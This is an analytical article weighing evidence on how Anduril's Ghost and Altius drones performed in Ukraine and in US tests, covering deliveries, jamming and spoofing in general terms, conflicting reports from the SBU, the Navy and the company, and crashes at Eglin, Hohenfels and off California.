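# Anduril's Altius and Ghost drones in Ukraine: performance, jamming and the evidence

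## The drones, the deliveries to Ukraine and how jamming works

Since 2022 the American weapons company Anduril Industries has supplied Ukraine with two kinds of drone: Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter, and Altius, a winged drone that can carry a warhead. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In November 2025, Reuters's *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that the first Ghosts had struggled against Russian electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment. The Wall Street Journal published *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) the same day. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, a Ukrainian summary of the Journal article, reported that the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had stopped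 using Altius in 2024.

Luckey founded Anduril in 2017, after selling the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook. In *How AI Is Changing Warfare*, an interview on the site of the venture capital firm a16z, Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, described the founding idea as a bet that armies would want many cheap autonomous systems and software to interpret their sensor data. That software, Lattice, automates mission planning and flight on Ghost and lets one operator direct several Altius drones at once.

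### Ghost and Altius

The figures in the table are Anduril's own. *DSEI 2023* (Torp Petersen and Parakala, 2023), a report from a London arms fair, gives those for the two Ghosts. Kadidal's *Taiwan acquires first batch of Altius-600M loitering munitions* gives the smaller Altius's range and endurance, and TWZ's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) gives its payload and the figures for the larger one. A loitering munition is a drone that circles while it looks for a target and then destroys itself by striking it.

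| | Ghost | Ghost X | Altius-600M | Altius-700M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Loitering munition | Loitering munition |
| Launch | Vertical take-off | Vertical take-off | From a tube, by air, land or sea | From a tube, by air, land or sea |
| Range | 12 km | 12 km, or 25 km with a long-range radio kit | 440 km | 160 km |
| Endurance | 55 minutes | 75 minutes | Over 4 hours | 75 minutes |
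| Payload | 4.5 kg | 9 kg | 1.4 to 3.2 kg | 15 kg |

Adding a better radio doubles Ghost X's range, so the control link (the radio connection that carries commands to the drone and video back) limits its range well before the batteries do. An enemy who weakens that link shortens the drone's range.

Published figures for these aircraft vary considerably. Airforce Technology reported more than 100 minutes of flight for an earlier model, Ghost 4, nearly twice what Anduril later gave for Ghost. A US Army product manager quoted by Roaten (2026), in *US Army to fire armed LRPF from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*, put the range of the armed Altius-700M at about 290 km, while Anduril had given 160 km. Some articles give the 700M a range of 500 km, but that figure is for the unarmed Altius-700. Parsch (2024), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, warns that his own numbers for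 the Altius-600 may be inaccurate, and they do seem inconsistent, since four hours at his listed top speed of 90 km/h would cover 360 km, well short of the advertised 440 km. All of these figures are best treated as fair-weather maximums, and none describes flight under jamming.

Area-I, a drone maker that Anduril bought in 2021, designed Altius to launch from aircraft in flight as well as from trucks and ships. DefenseScoop's *US commits to procuring a variety of additional drones for Ukraine* gives the full name as "Air-Launched, Tube-Integrated, Unmanned System". The wings and tail fold so that the drone fits in a tube, and spring open once it is clear. TWZ's *Our First Look At An ALTIUS-600M Loitering Munition Detonating* reports that American crews have released the basic Altius-600 from Black Hawk helicopters, C-130 transports and the weapons bay of another drone. On the ground, a pneumatic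 launcher pushes it out of the tube.

The armed versions came in October 2022. Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, told Breaking Defense, in *Meet Anduril's new loitering munitions* (2022), that customers wanted more range and more time in the air, particularly for the Indo-Pacific, where distances are vast. That helps explain why the 600M, which carries at most about 3 kg of explosive or sensors, trades warhead size for range. The 700M gives up most of that range for a larger warhead, which Anduril compares to the one on a Hellfire missile and recommends for use against tanks and vessels.

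### What reached Ukraine

Luckey travelled to Kyiv within days of the full-scale invasion and met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), an NPR report, he said that Anduril had had hardware in the country "since the second week of the war", but he did not say what it was. Reuters reported that about 40 Ghost drones were sent early in the conflict, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter. Reuters spoke to former Anduril staff, military officials and people working with drones at the front, but did not say which group this person belonged to.

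Altius followed in 2023. On 24 February, the Department of Defense announced a $2 billion aid package that included the Altius-600, but gave no quantity (*Biden Administration Announces Additional Security Assistance for Ukraine*). The announcement marked the start of contracting for new equipment, so it does not prove that any drones had arrived. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Anduril initially sent about 100 Altius drones during 2023. These were probably 600s, the smaller type, because the aid package named only that model and Anduril did not fire a 700M with a live warhead until September. A 2024 article carried by OODA Loop says the US government was buying "hundreds" of Altius-600Ms for Ukraine. Both figures could be right, because the 100 were an initial shipment and the "hundreds" were purchases.

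Ghost X reached the front in December 2023, according to Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior. An unnamed source in Defense One's *Newest Replicator drones proven on battlefields of Ukraine* said that Ukrainians had been using it since the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Anduril's date is much more likely, because the company unveiled the aircraft on 12 September 2023 (C4ISRNET, *Anduril announces Ghost-X with more payload capacity, longer flights*, 2023) and describes it as a redesign that drew on Ukrainian experience with the older model. Defense One's source may have used the new name for the old Ghost.

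The best-documented delivery is the British one. On 6 March 2025 the UK government announced contracts worth nearly £30 million with Anduril's British subsidiary for Altius-600M and 700M drones, launchers and spare parts. The money came from the International Fund for Ukraine, which Britain administers and several other countries pay into. The stated purpose was to counter Russia in the Black Sea, but the announcement did not give the number of drones. In November the British defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had recently received them. Molinelli (2025), in *30 million pounds order for ALTIUS 700 and 600 for Ukraine*, suspected that part of the order was for unarmed reconnaissance versions, because a ministry graphic quoted four hours of endurance. This is weak evidence, because Anduril advertises the same endurance for the armed 600M.

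Some trade reporting has conflated the 2023 shipment with the 2025 contract. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes about 100 Altius drones delivered in 2023 under a $40 million contract for the Black Sea. The drones were delivered in 2023, but the $40 million is Reuters' conversion of the £30 million that Britain committed in 2025. The two figures therefore provide no basis for a price of $400,000 per drone.

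Anduril's own total is the least precise figure. The company told Reuters that it had "shipped hundreds of Anduril systems to Ukraine". In the same article, Reuters says Anduril claimed to have sent hundreds of Altius drones specifically, but the quoted words would also cover Ghosts and other equipment. Even hundreds of Altius drones would be a small number for this war. Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, said in November 2024 that one million drones had gone to the front that year and that 96% of them were Ukrainian-made.

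### How jamming and spoofing work

A drone in flight typically relies on two radio systems. It uses satellite navigation to find its position and a control link to communicate with its operator. An enemy can attack either system alone, with different effects.

Navigation satellites, including those of the American GPS, continuously broadcast the time and their own positions. The drone's receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance. With signals from four satellites, it can calculate its latitude, longitude and height, and the error in its own clock. The autopilot compares this position with the planned route and steers to correct any deviation. A timing error of one millionth of a second puts a distance wrong by 300 metres. The signals travel some 20,000 km and are very faint when they arrive, which is the weakness that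 electronic warfare exploits.

Jamming means drowning out a signal with a stronger one on the same frequency. When a jammer covers the satellite navigation band, the drone's receiver can no longer work out its position. The drone can keep flying for a while by estimating its movement from gyroscopes, accelerometers, compass and airspeed, but small errors add up, and a shift in the wind can push a light aircraft kilometres off course.

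Spoofing means sending false satellite signals, so that the receiver computes a wrong position and reports it as valid. If the false signals place a drone one kilometre east of its route when it is actually on it, the autopilot will fly one kilometre west to correct, and the operator's map may still show the drone on course.

Whether jamming breaks the control link depends on how strong the jamming is relative to the operator's signal at the receiving antenna. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of distance, so a drone 20 km from its operator and 2 km from a jammer of equal power receives the jamming 100 times more strongly than the commands. The ratio worsens as the drone approaches a target protected by a jammer. Directional antennas and frequency hopping help, but only up to a point. When the link fails, the operator loses the video and can no longer give orders, and the drone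 circles, lands, continues or flies home, depending on its programming. It can't fly home if it has also lost satellite navigation, because it needs to know its position.

Terrain can also disrupt a drone's radio link and navigation. The radios that drones commonly use need a more or less clear line of sight, so a hill between operator and drone can cut the link even without jamming, and a link already weakened by terrain takes less jamming to break. Even over flat ground, the curve of the earth limits the range of an antenna at ground level to about 40 km for a drone flying at 100 metres and about 130 km for a drone at 1,000 metres. An Altius-600M flying its full 440 km therefore needs a relay or must fly much of the way without contact with its operator. Climbing restores the line of sight but also exposes the drone to more distant jammers. Flying low can put a ridge between the drone and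 a jammer, but the drone then loses its link. Hills and buildings also block signals from satellites near the horizon and reflect signals from others, which leaves a receiver with fewer good measurements even before any jamming. A drone that has lost its position can no longer match its height to a map of the ground ahead. The person with direct knowledge of the Ghost shipment told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could derail flight plans.

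### Three abilities called autonomy

Anduril's answer to jamming is autonomy, a word that covers at least three separate abilities. A drone can have one and lack the others.

One response to jamming is to navigate without satellites. C4ISRNET described an optional module for Ghost X that navigates by camera. Such systems track how the ground moves beneath the aircraft or match it against stored images, so they can fail in darkness, fog or snow, or over open water. Because the module is optional, a given Ghost X may not have it.

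A drone can also cope with jamming by continuing without a control link. The Altius-600M can fly a programmed route with no operator, according to Militarnyi's *Anduril Shows Altius 600M in Action for the First Time in Ukraine*. Defense One's source instead described drones that relay one another's data and move out of a jammer's reach to restore contact. That technique preserves a link, so it doesn't help a lone drone that has lost its link permanently.

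The remaining ability is recognising and pursuing a target. Luckey told NPR that Altius has "a brain on it" that can look for targets, identify them and fly into them, and that this makes it very hard to stop. The company told TWZ, more narrowly, that a human operator decides on the strike once the drone has found a target, and the onboard software then completes the attack. If an operator must approve each target during the flight, a jammer that cuts the control link before approval prevents the strike, however good the software is.

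A hypothetical attack drone flies at 100 km/h towards a parked air-defence vehicle 50 km away. After 20 km it loses satellite navigation, and the crosswind increases by 20 km/h. The remaining 30 km take 18 minutes, in which an uncorrected drone drifts 6 km to one side. Camera navigation would prevent that drift. Ten kilometres from the target, a jammer cuts the control link. A drone built to turn back when this happens returns with its warhead, while one that can continue alone flies on to the coordinates it received before launch. But the vehicle has moved 300 metres since then, so the drone hits an empty field unless it can recognise the vehicle and follow it. Target recognition alone would not be enough, because a drone 6 km off course has its camera pointed at the wrong ground.

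## How the drones fared in Ukraine: users, governments and the company

Four people told Reuters about problems with Anduril's Ghost drone, and the Wall Street Journal separately reported the problems SBU soldiers had with its Altius. The evidence in the drones' favour comes mainly from Anduril, with some support from the British defence ministry. Neither the critics nor the company has given a count of launches and hits, so any assessment of the drones depends heavily on who the sources are and what they could have seen.

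### Complaints from the front

Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people for reporting that also covered crashes in the United States and Germany. Four people familiar with the matter said that the first Ghost model struggled to withstand Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. Only one of them, who had direct knowledge of the Ghost shipment, said that Anduril had misjudged terrain and satellite jamming. The Bitcoin Pulse's *Australia and Anduril* (2026), a blog post critical of the company, attributes that explanation to all four. Their accounts are fairly good evidence that soldiers were frustrated, but the explanation comes from one unnamed person. That person may have been well placed to know. A former employee, for example, could have seen how the company planned its flights, unlike a soldier at the front.

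Reuters quoted only Anduril and the British ministry on Altius in combat. The case against Altius therefore rests on the Journal's article of 27 November 2025. Báo Nghệ An's *Altius 600M faces difficulties against Russian electronic warfare in Ukraine* (2025), a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of that article, reports that the Journal's sources in the SBU's front-line forces found that Altius frequently crashed or missed its target, and that the service stopped using it in 2024. Soldiers who launched the drones would know that one had crashed or missed, but they would be less able to tell why, because a jammed link, a false position and a broken part can look much alike from a ground station. Summaries of the article do not give the number of drones the SBU launched or quote any official statement from the service.

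Most of these summaries attribute the drones' failures to Russian jamming, but it is less certain that the Journal did. Militarnyi opens with the drones' vulnerability to electronic warfare, but credits the Journal only with finding that they lost communication and failed to hit targets. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reports crashes and misses without naming a cause. Azman, in *Ukrainian Security Service SBU Halts Altius UAVs' Operation*, and Báo Nghệ An do credit the Journal with a finding about jamming. Counting summaries can't settle what the Journal reported, because they all depend on its one article and some seem to depend on each other. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*, for example, follows Militarnyi's account almost sentence by sentence.

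Jamming probably played a part, because Anduril has acknowledged that Altius struggled under electronic warfare early in the war. But jamming explains the misses better than the crashes. An autopilot can keep a drone in the air when the control link fails, so a drone that falls soon after launch more likely has a mechanical or software fault. Even a drone that has lost both its link and its position may fly on until its battery runs out.

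### The 10 to 15 percent hit rate

The only published performance figure comes from a November 2025 Anduril blog post, which Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet* identifies as "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built". In Chomsky's account of the post, Altius and Ghost struggled early in the conflict under electronic warfare that left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. That figure describes many drones in the war and was not measured for Altius, and it can't be a combined rate for Anduril's two drones because Ghost doesn't strike targets. The Bitcoin Pulse changes "many" to "most" and adds that Anduril's systems were no exception, which makes the figure sound like a result for Altius. Anduril was probably repeating a common estimate. The CSIS think-tank study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*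 gives 10 to 20 percent for drones without autonomous navigation.

If the hit rate of 10 to 15 percent did hold for Altius, each hit would take roughly seven to ten drones on average. Sending ten drones at one target would still not guarantee a hit. At a 10 percent hit rate, all ten would miss about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A commander who wanted a 90 percent chance of at least one hit would need 22 drones at a 10 percent hit rate, or 15 drones at 15 percent.

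This calculation treats every launch as independent, which is unrealistic under jamming. If a jammer beside the target defeats the first drone, it will probably defeat nine more with the same radio and software, so a larger salvo gains very little. When the jammer is off, most of the ten might get through. Two users could therefore have very different experiences of the same drone, depending on how well the Russians defended their targets.

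Anduril may well know Altius's real rate. In Chomsky's account, the company says it has kept engineers in Ukraine almost continuously, at its own expense, to work alongside units, observe its systems and collect data. But the figure it published was for drones in general.

### Claims of success

In March 2025, Luckey said that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Reuters reported the claim without any list of targets, dates or footage, and Luckey has a commercial interest in it. "Hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million. If Ukraine had launched all of the roughly 100 Altius drones in the first shipment, and 10 to 15 percent had hit, which is the general rate, each hit would have had to destroy $13 million to $20 million of equipment on average. With 300 drones, the average falls to between $4.4 million and $6.7 million. Air-defence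 radars and missile launchers can be worth that much, but trucks and most guns are not. The claim could be true only if the drones mostly hit expensive equipment or if Altius did much better than the general rate.

Fedorov's statement that 96% of Ukraine's drones were Ukrainian-made does not refute Luckey's claim, although DroneXL (2025) presents the two as contradictory. Fedorov was counting drones, not damage, and a small number of drones could destroy a lot of valuable equipment.

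Anduril also told Reuters, again without giving numbers, that its systems had "proven effective against a large number of high-value enemy assets". In July 2025, according to the Polish outlet Altair, the company published its first photograph of an Altius-600M in combat in Ukraine, taking off at night. The photograph is evidence that the drone was used, but it doesn't show whether it hit anything. The flight may also have taken place long before July 2025, so the photograph does not prove that any unit was using Altius after the SBU stopped. In September, Luckey posted a picture of himself carrying a large metal case, with a caption about "another truckload of leverage for Ukraine", but did not say what was inside.

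The only favourable testimony about Altius from outside the company comes from the British defence ministry, which told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had "expressed their satisfaction" with the drones. This account is second-hand, and neither the ministry nor the Navy is neutral. Britain arranged the order, and its defence secretary, John Healey, announced it during a visit to Anduril in Washington, according to Jennings in *Ukraine conflict*. The Navy relies on foreign donors and has good reason to thank them. The ministry described no strikes, and the drones had only recently arrived, so the Navy may have been pleased with the delivery or with trials rather than with results in combat.

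Ukraine's Armed Forces, which include the Navy, declined to comment on how Anduril's equipment performed, citing state secrecy laws. They would presumably have given the same answer about a drone that worked well, so their refusal is not evidence either way. But it means the Navy has not confirmed the ministry's remark.

### Whether the SBU and the Navy disagree

The SBU's decision and the Navy's reported satisfaction look contradictory, but the two services had different tasks and received their drones at different times.

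| | SBU | Ukrainian Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Stopped using Altius in 2024 | Received Altius in 2025 |
| Drones | Probably Altius-600s from the 2023 shipment | Altius-600M and Altius-700M |
| Typical targets | Command centres, electronic warfare systems, other high-value targets | Russian forces in the Black Sea |
| Reported experience | Crashes and missed targets | Satisfaction |
| Who reported it | SBU soldiers, through the Journal | British defence ministry, through Reuters |

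Jamming would have hurt the SBU more than most users, because a drone sent to destroy a jammer flies into the strongest jamming. Báo Nghệ An reports that the SBU's Alpha commando unit specialises in disrupting command centres and electronic warfare systems and in striking other valuable targets with drones. Azman argues that the SBU's strikes on critical assets demand high resistance to jamming. He adds that the service already relies mostly on Ukrainian-made systems, which are easier to adjust to new Russian countermeasures than foreign ones. With those alternatives, the SBU could reasonably have dropped Altius even if it sometimes worked.

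Over the Black Sea, no hills block radio links, and jammers are probably sparser than along the land front, although Russian ships and coastal bases can have their own. But ships are moving targets, and camera navigation is less reliable at sea. The Navy's drones also arrived after the SBU had stopped using its own, by which time Anduril had had time to change the software and radios.

Both accounts can therefore be true. They would conflict if the Navy had used the same version of Altius against similarly defended targets on land, but the British ministry did not report that it had.

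### From "the SBU stopped" to "Ukraine stopped"

Much of the later coverage lost the distinction between one service and the whole country. News Nation America's *Sources detail how Anduril's fast-moving approach with its defense tech led to* (2025), a digest of the Journal article, shortened the finding to "Ukraine stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 due to problems". dev.ua reported that SBU fighters had problems with the drones, but that the "Defense Forces", a term that usually includes the army and other services, then stopped using them. RazomUA put a headline about Ukraine rejecting the drones above a text about the SBU. A caption in Azman's article attributes the decision to Ukraine's military intelligence service, which is a separate agency. In May 2026, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *Inside Anduril*, a Fortune profile of Schimpf, that failures of Altius, Ghost and other Anduril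 drones had reportedly led "Ukrainian forces to largely stop using them".

The broader wording changes the finding considerably, because the SBU is one service and its decision does not bind Ukraine's Army or Navy. If the whole country had rejected Altius in 2024, Britain would have had little reason to order more for the Navy in March 2025. The SBU's decision also concerned only Altius, so it is not evidence that anyone abandoned Ghost.

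Semafor made a similar change to Reuters' reporting when it wrote that Anduril's drones had had "limited impact" in Ukraine. Reuters had written this about Western drone makers in general, including Anduril.

### Anduril's explanations

Anduril does not dispute that its early drones had trouble. Its spokesperson, Prior, told Reuters that "everyone was having problems" with jamming from the outset of the war. Babel's summary of an earlier Wall Street Journal report supports this, describing drones from Skydio, another American maker, flying off course and getting lost. But widespread problems do not show whether Ghost did better or worse than its rivals.

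Anduril responded to Ghost's problems with a redesigned model, Ghost X, which, according to Prior, "proved that the lessons learned earlier in the year were addressed". Chomsky also reports the company's claim that Ghost X met new performance standards in Ukraine and in the US government's electronic warfare tests, but gives no results. In November 2024 a source told Defense One that facing Russian electronic warfare had helped Anduril develop techniques that could also work against China. The article described the source only as familiar with the matter, so it is hard to know whether this was an outside judgement or the company's own. None of these accounts names a Ukrainian user. The four people who criticised Ghost to Reuters were talking about the first model, so their complaints are not evidence that Ghost X failed in Ukraine.

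The redesign was slow by the standards of this war. Schimpf told Michigan Public in July 2024 that, by various Ukrainian estimates, a drone has a life span of about four weeks. He seems to have meant the time before the Russians learn to counter it, since he then asked whether a maker can "respond and adapt". If the first Ghosts arrived in the spring of 2022, about 20 months passed before Ghost X reached the front. Anduril could update software in the meantime, and Prior said that its teams push updates in real time, but software can only partly make up for a weak radio or a poor antenna.

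Schimpf gave a different explanation for Altius. He admitted to Garfinkle in May 2026 that the drone had not matched Ukraine's needs. He said Anduril had designed it to launch from aircraft, which suits American forces because they usually fight far from their bases. Ukraine was better served by cheap drones that it could launch from the ground and build in large numbers. Schimpf said that if the war were to start a year later, Anduril would first send Barracuda, its long-range missile.

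This argument is about fit. A drone that loses its link and misses its target has failed technically, whatever it cost, but a drone can also work well and still be a poor fit. Suppose a unit can afford either one drone that hits 90 percent of the time or ten cheap drones that each hit 15 percent of the time. The expensive drone averages 0.9 hits and the ten cheap ones together average 1.5, so the cheap ones are the better purchase even though the expensive one rarely misses.

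Schimpf's explanation does not account for the crashes and misses that SBU soldiers reported. The two may be indirectly connected, because a drone launched from the ground lacks the long line of sight of one released at high altitude and has no launching aircraft to relay its signals. But Anduril had also advertised Altius for launch from trucks and ships, so the Ukrainians were not improvising. The company's blog post had also already acknowledged that electronic warfare hampered the drone. Altius probably suffered from both problems in Ukraine, and each would have made the other worse, because the more drones a unit needs for one hit, the more the price of each drone matters.

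In the United States, Altius is still used in the way Schimpf described. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm of Altius-700* (2026) reports that a helicopter launched a group of the larger drones in August 2026. The launch supports his point about fit, but it doesn't show how the drones would perform under Russian jamming.

The timing of the company's admissions is open to criticism. Luckey made the claim about Russian losses after the SBU had reportedly given up on Altius, and Anduril published its blog post only after Reuters asked it for comment. Defense Tech Signals, a newsletter whose author had spoken to acquaintances who used Anduril's systems, accepts that test failures are normal but objects to a company advertising battlefield readiness to win contracts and then describing its products as still in development when users complain. The objection seems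 fair when applied to Luckey's claim, but it is weaker for Ghost, because Anduril redesigned that drone.

Anduril told Fortune that Ukraine continues to use Altius, and Garfinkle reports that Schimpf's growth plans include selling it in volume to Ukraine and Taiwan. Continued use is consistent with the SBU's decision, since the Navy has its own supply. The sales plan is harder to reconcile with Schimpf's view that Ukraine needed something cheaper, unless he expects the price to fall or intends Altius for a narrower role, such as attacking ships.

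## Crashes, exercises and later purchases outside Ukraine

Anduril's drones have also crashed in the United States and Germany. Failures outside Ukraine are easier to confirm than those in Ukraine, because an Air Force test summary describes one crash, a video shows another, and sailors wrote a report on a failure of drone boats running Anduril's software. Most of the evidence in the drones' favour also comes from exercises and tests outside Ukraine.

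### The Altius falls at Eglin

In November 2025 a US military plane released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether the drone could take flight and conduct surveillance. It nosedived 8,000 feet (2.4 km) into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters based both accounts on the Air Force's test summary, which is stronger evidence than recollection. The Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration took place but declined to comment further.

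Reuters did not report a cause or say which version of Altius fell. American crews had already released the Altius-600 from several kinds of aircraft, so the failures would be less surprising if the drones were a newer version or the launching aircraft was unfamiliar.

Anduril's spokesperson, Prior, called the incidents Reuters documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. Anduril's November 2025 blog post, according to Chomsky, described another Altius problem, in which a software fault made the launch tube recoil in a way that raised safety concerns. The company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault, and "two days later, Altius flew successfully". This may have happened during the same series of tests, but Chomsky's account gives no cause for either fall.

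### Ghost X in a German winter

Ten months before the Eglin tests, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at Hohenfels, a US Army training area in Germany. A video of the crash appeared on an Instagram account run by an Army veteran, and Reuters verified that the video came from an exercise that began in mid-January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. In its blog post, the company added that the crash happened during a practice run and that soldiers went on to fly Ghost X successfully in the exercise.

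The soldiers belonged to the 3rd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division, which the Army had chosen to test new equipment. Major Geoffrey Carmichael, a division spokesperson, told Reuters that Ghost X had "demonstrated strong performance in cold, high-altitude, and hot-weather environments" but needed improvement, "particularly power management in extreme cold". He was describing the drone's general record, so his comment does not contradict the rotor explanation.

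The brigade's commander, Colonel Joshua Glonek, described the effects of the cold slightly differently in Breaking Defense's *Frozen drones and robotic mules* (2025). He said that it barely affected the batteries of medium- and long-range drones, the group that includes Ghost X. It affected smaller drones badly, and one Skydio model that could fly for 20 minutes in warmer tests flew for only four or five. Ghost X's main problem was ice from freezing fog, which coated the rotor blades and sometimes forced soldiers to ground the aircraft. Glonek still called Ghost X a "very effective system". He also said, in Defense One's *Chilling effects* (2025), that some of the brigade's drones broke and others crashed. He did not name the makes, so the filmed crash may not have been the only one involving a Ghost X.

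Heat caused a different problem when soldiers flew Ghost X at Fort Polk, Louisiana, on an August morning, according to DroneXL's *US Army consumer drones triples kill rate* (2025), which draws on a New York Times article. At 35°C everything glowed white on the thermal camera, and the team needed more than an hour to find three of four hidden scout positions.

According to Anduril's blog post, the brigade flew Ghost X for more than 200 hours over nearly 400 sorties, and 13 Army units flew it for more than 1,200 hours in a year. The brigade's sorties lasted about half an hour on average, less than half of the advertised 75 minutes. Short missions could explain this as easily as weak batteries. The company did not say how many of the sorties ended in a crash, so the crash rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

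### What the "300 percent" measures

Anduril also wrote that the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" in the exercise than units without Ghost X. The figure comes from the Army, which did not attribute it to Ghost X. *Infantry brigades shift to mobile brigades in Army transformation* (Defense News, 2025) gives Glonek's version of the figure. *Army leaders propose bolstering lethality through transformation* (Lacdan, 2025) reports the version that General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, gave to Congress. DroneXL reports the Army officials' version.

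| Speaker | Claimed improvement | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Glonek | 300% more lethal, with 50% fewer rounds | Artillery fire, through drones' accuracy |
| George | 300 percent more effective | "Lethal targeting" by one brigade |
| Senior Army officials | Three times as many kills | The brigade, compared with typical units |
| Anduril | 300 percent more effective | The brigade, compared with units without Ghost X |

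Three times as many kills is not quite the same as 300 percent more. If a typical brigade killed 100 enemy soldiers in an exercise, the first would be 300 and the second 400. The kills were all simulated, and it is unclear whether Glonek meant the total or the number per round. If he meant the number per round, halving the rounds would leave the total at only 1.5 to 2 times the usual figure.

Whichever measure is right, Ghost X was only one of many changes. The brigade had drones from several makers, with counts ranging from 144 to more than 200. It also had loitering munitions, light vehicles and new "strike companies" that combined scouts, drones and mortars. One success owed more to decoys than to any drone. DroneXL reports that the brigade set up three inflatable cannons, which tricked the opposing force into firing and revealing its real guns. Glonek's troops then destroyed all three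 real guns.

Ghost X probably did contribute. Drones observed about 90 percent of the brigade's fire missions, and Glonek said his soldiers used Ghost X to direct artillery, mortars and loitering munitions. But isolating its effect would require comparing the brigade with a similar one that had the same equipment except for a different reconnaissance drone. Major Mark Matthey, an officer in the opposing force, said in DefenseScoop's *Army 'transforming-in-contact' unit using more drones than ever before* that the mass of drones was unlike anything he had faced in seven exercises, which is a comment on their number rather than on a particular model. In March 2026 George repeated the figure in Axios' *Inside the 82nd Airborne's machine-fueled fight*, this time crediting "the machines" in general.

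### The drone boats off California

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats off California, using Lattice to control them. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal passage reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that over a dozen stopped. The stalled boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and military personnel took until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them to shore.

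In a routine follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations". They saw an "extreme risk to force" and thought people could die unless someone corrected the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The sailors' report deserves considerable weight because they were writing for the Navy, not the press, but their warning about deaths was only a prediction.

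Anduril's blog post attributed the towing to a software fault that the company fixed before testing resumed. In TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025), Luckey replied that a boat had correctly stopped after receiving a faulty command. Both explanations can be true, since stopping is a sensible response to a bad command, but some part of the system had to produce it. A fleet of stationary boats is also dangerous to anyone sailing nearby.

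The Daily Upside also reports that in August 2025 a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, before a planned test flight. It reports too that Anvil, one of Anduril's interceptor drones, crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

### Successful Altius tests

Anduril's favourable figures for Altius are hard to interpret. Prior told Reuters that the drone had flown "more than 2,000 hours" in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not give the results. Militarnyi reports that, in results Anduril released in 2024, the armed Altius-700M made six direct hits in six missions at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. One target was a mock-up of an anti-aircraft missile system. Six out of six is a good result, but the sample is small. A drone with a 61 percent hit rate would have a 5 percent chance of achieving it (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

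More recent tests have involved launches from helicopters. In April 2026 an Apache launched an Altius-700 for the first time, at Yuma Proving Ground. In August a Black Hawk crew launched several in the Mojave Desert during a three-day test phase of Project Convergence, an Army experiment. According to Anduril, which released a video, the drones found targets autonomously, shared data with one another and attacked. The aim is to let a crew scout and strike without flying near the enemy. The demonstration is evidence that Altius drones can launch from a helicopter and work as a group in desert heat. Militarnyi's report does not give the number of launches or failures.

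### Failure as a method

Anduril argues that frequent test failures make weapons better. Sherwood News' *Anduril's weapons systems have failed during several tests* quotes the company describing its approach as "moving fast, testing constantly, failing often, refining our work". Anduril's blog post says that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, so a few failures are a small part of the total. A test crash may destroy one drone but expose a fault that would have reached soldiers if the company had tested less to avoid crashes.

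History offers some support for the view that failed tests are a normal part of development. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* recalls that an American Thor missile exploded just above its launch pad in 1957, and that the CIA's Corona spy satellites failed 12 times before one returned film. It also quotes Luckey as saying, "We aren't going to slow down." Hart argues in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* that an explosion is better on the test range than on the battlefield. In an example from Anduril's own work, the Fury jet made its first flight in late October 2025, about two months after the engine damage, as Cushman (2025) reports in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*.

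Thor, Corona and Fury were all at an early stage when they failed, but Anduril had described Altius as battle-ready and had shipped it to Ukraine about two years before the falls at Eglin. A buyer would reasonably expect a battle-ready drone to fly when an aircraft releases it. The case of Ghost X is less clear-cut. The Army had already selected it when it crashed at Hohenfels, but the brigade's task was to experiment with new equipment and find its weaknesses.

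Prior described test failures as "natural – and intentional". That description fits a test in which engineers push a drone past its known limits to see what breaks, but not a rotor fault near soldiers or boats that stop in the middle of a Navy exercise. The defence also depends on Anduril finding and correcting the cause of each failure. Anduril says it did this for Ghost X and the boats, but it has not published a cause for the Eglin falls.

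Luckey pointed out that mature weapons have accidents too, saying that Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base, has more than 200 fires a year. He is less convincing when he says, as quoted by TBPN Digest, that the Oregon fire covered 0.0002 percent of the test site. If the fire burned 22 acres, the site would have to be 11 million acres, or about a sixth of Oregon. He may have been counting the airspace in which the drones can fly.

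Anduril also suggested that the critical stories shared a source, and in Semafor's *Anduril CEO*, Schimpf complained that established defence contractors were fighting dirty. A rival may have had a motive to leak the Air Force summary, but the summary could still be accurate.

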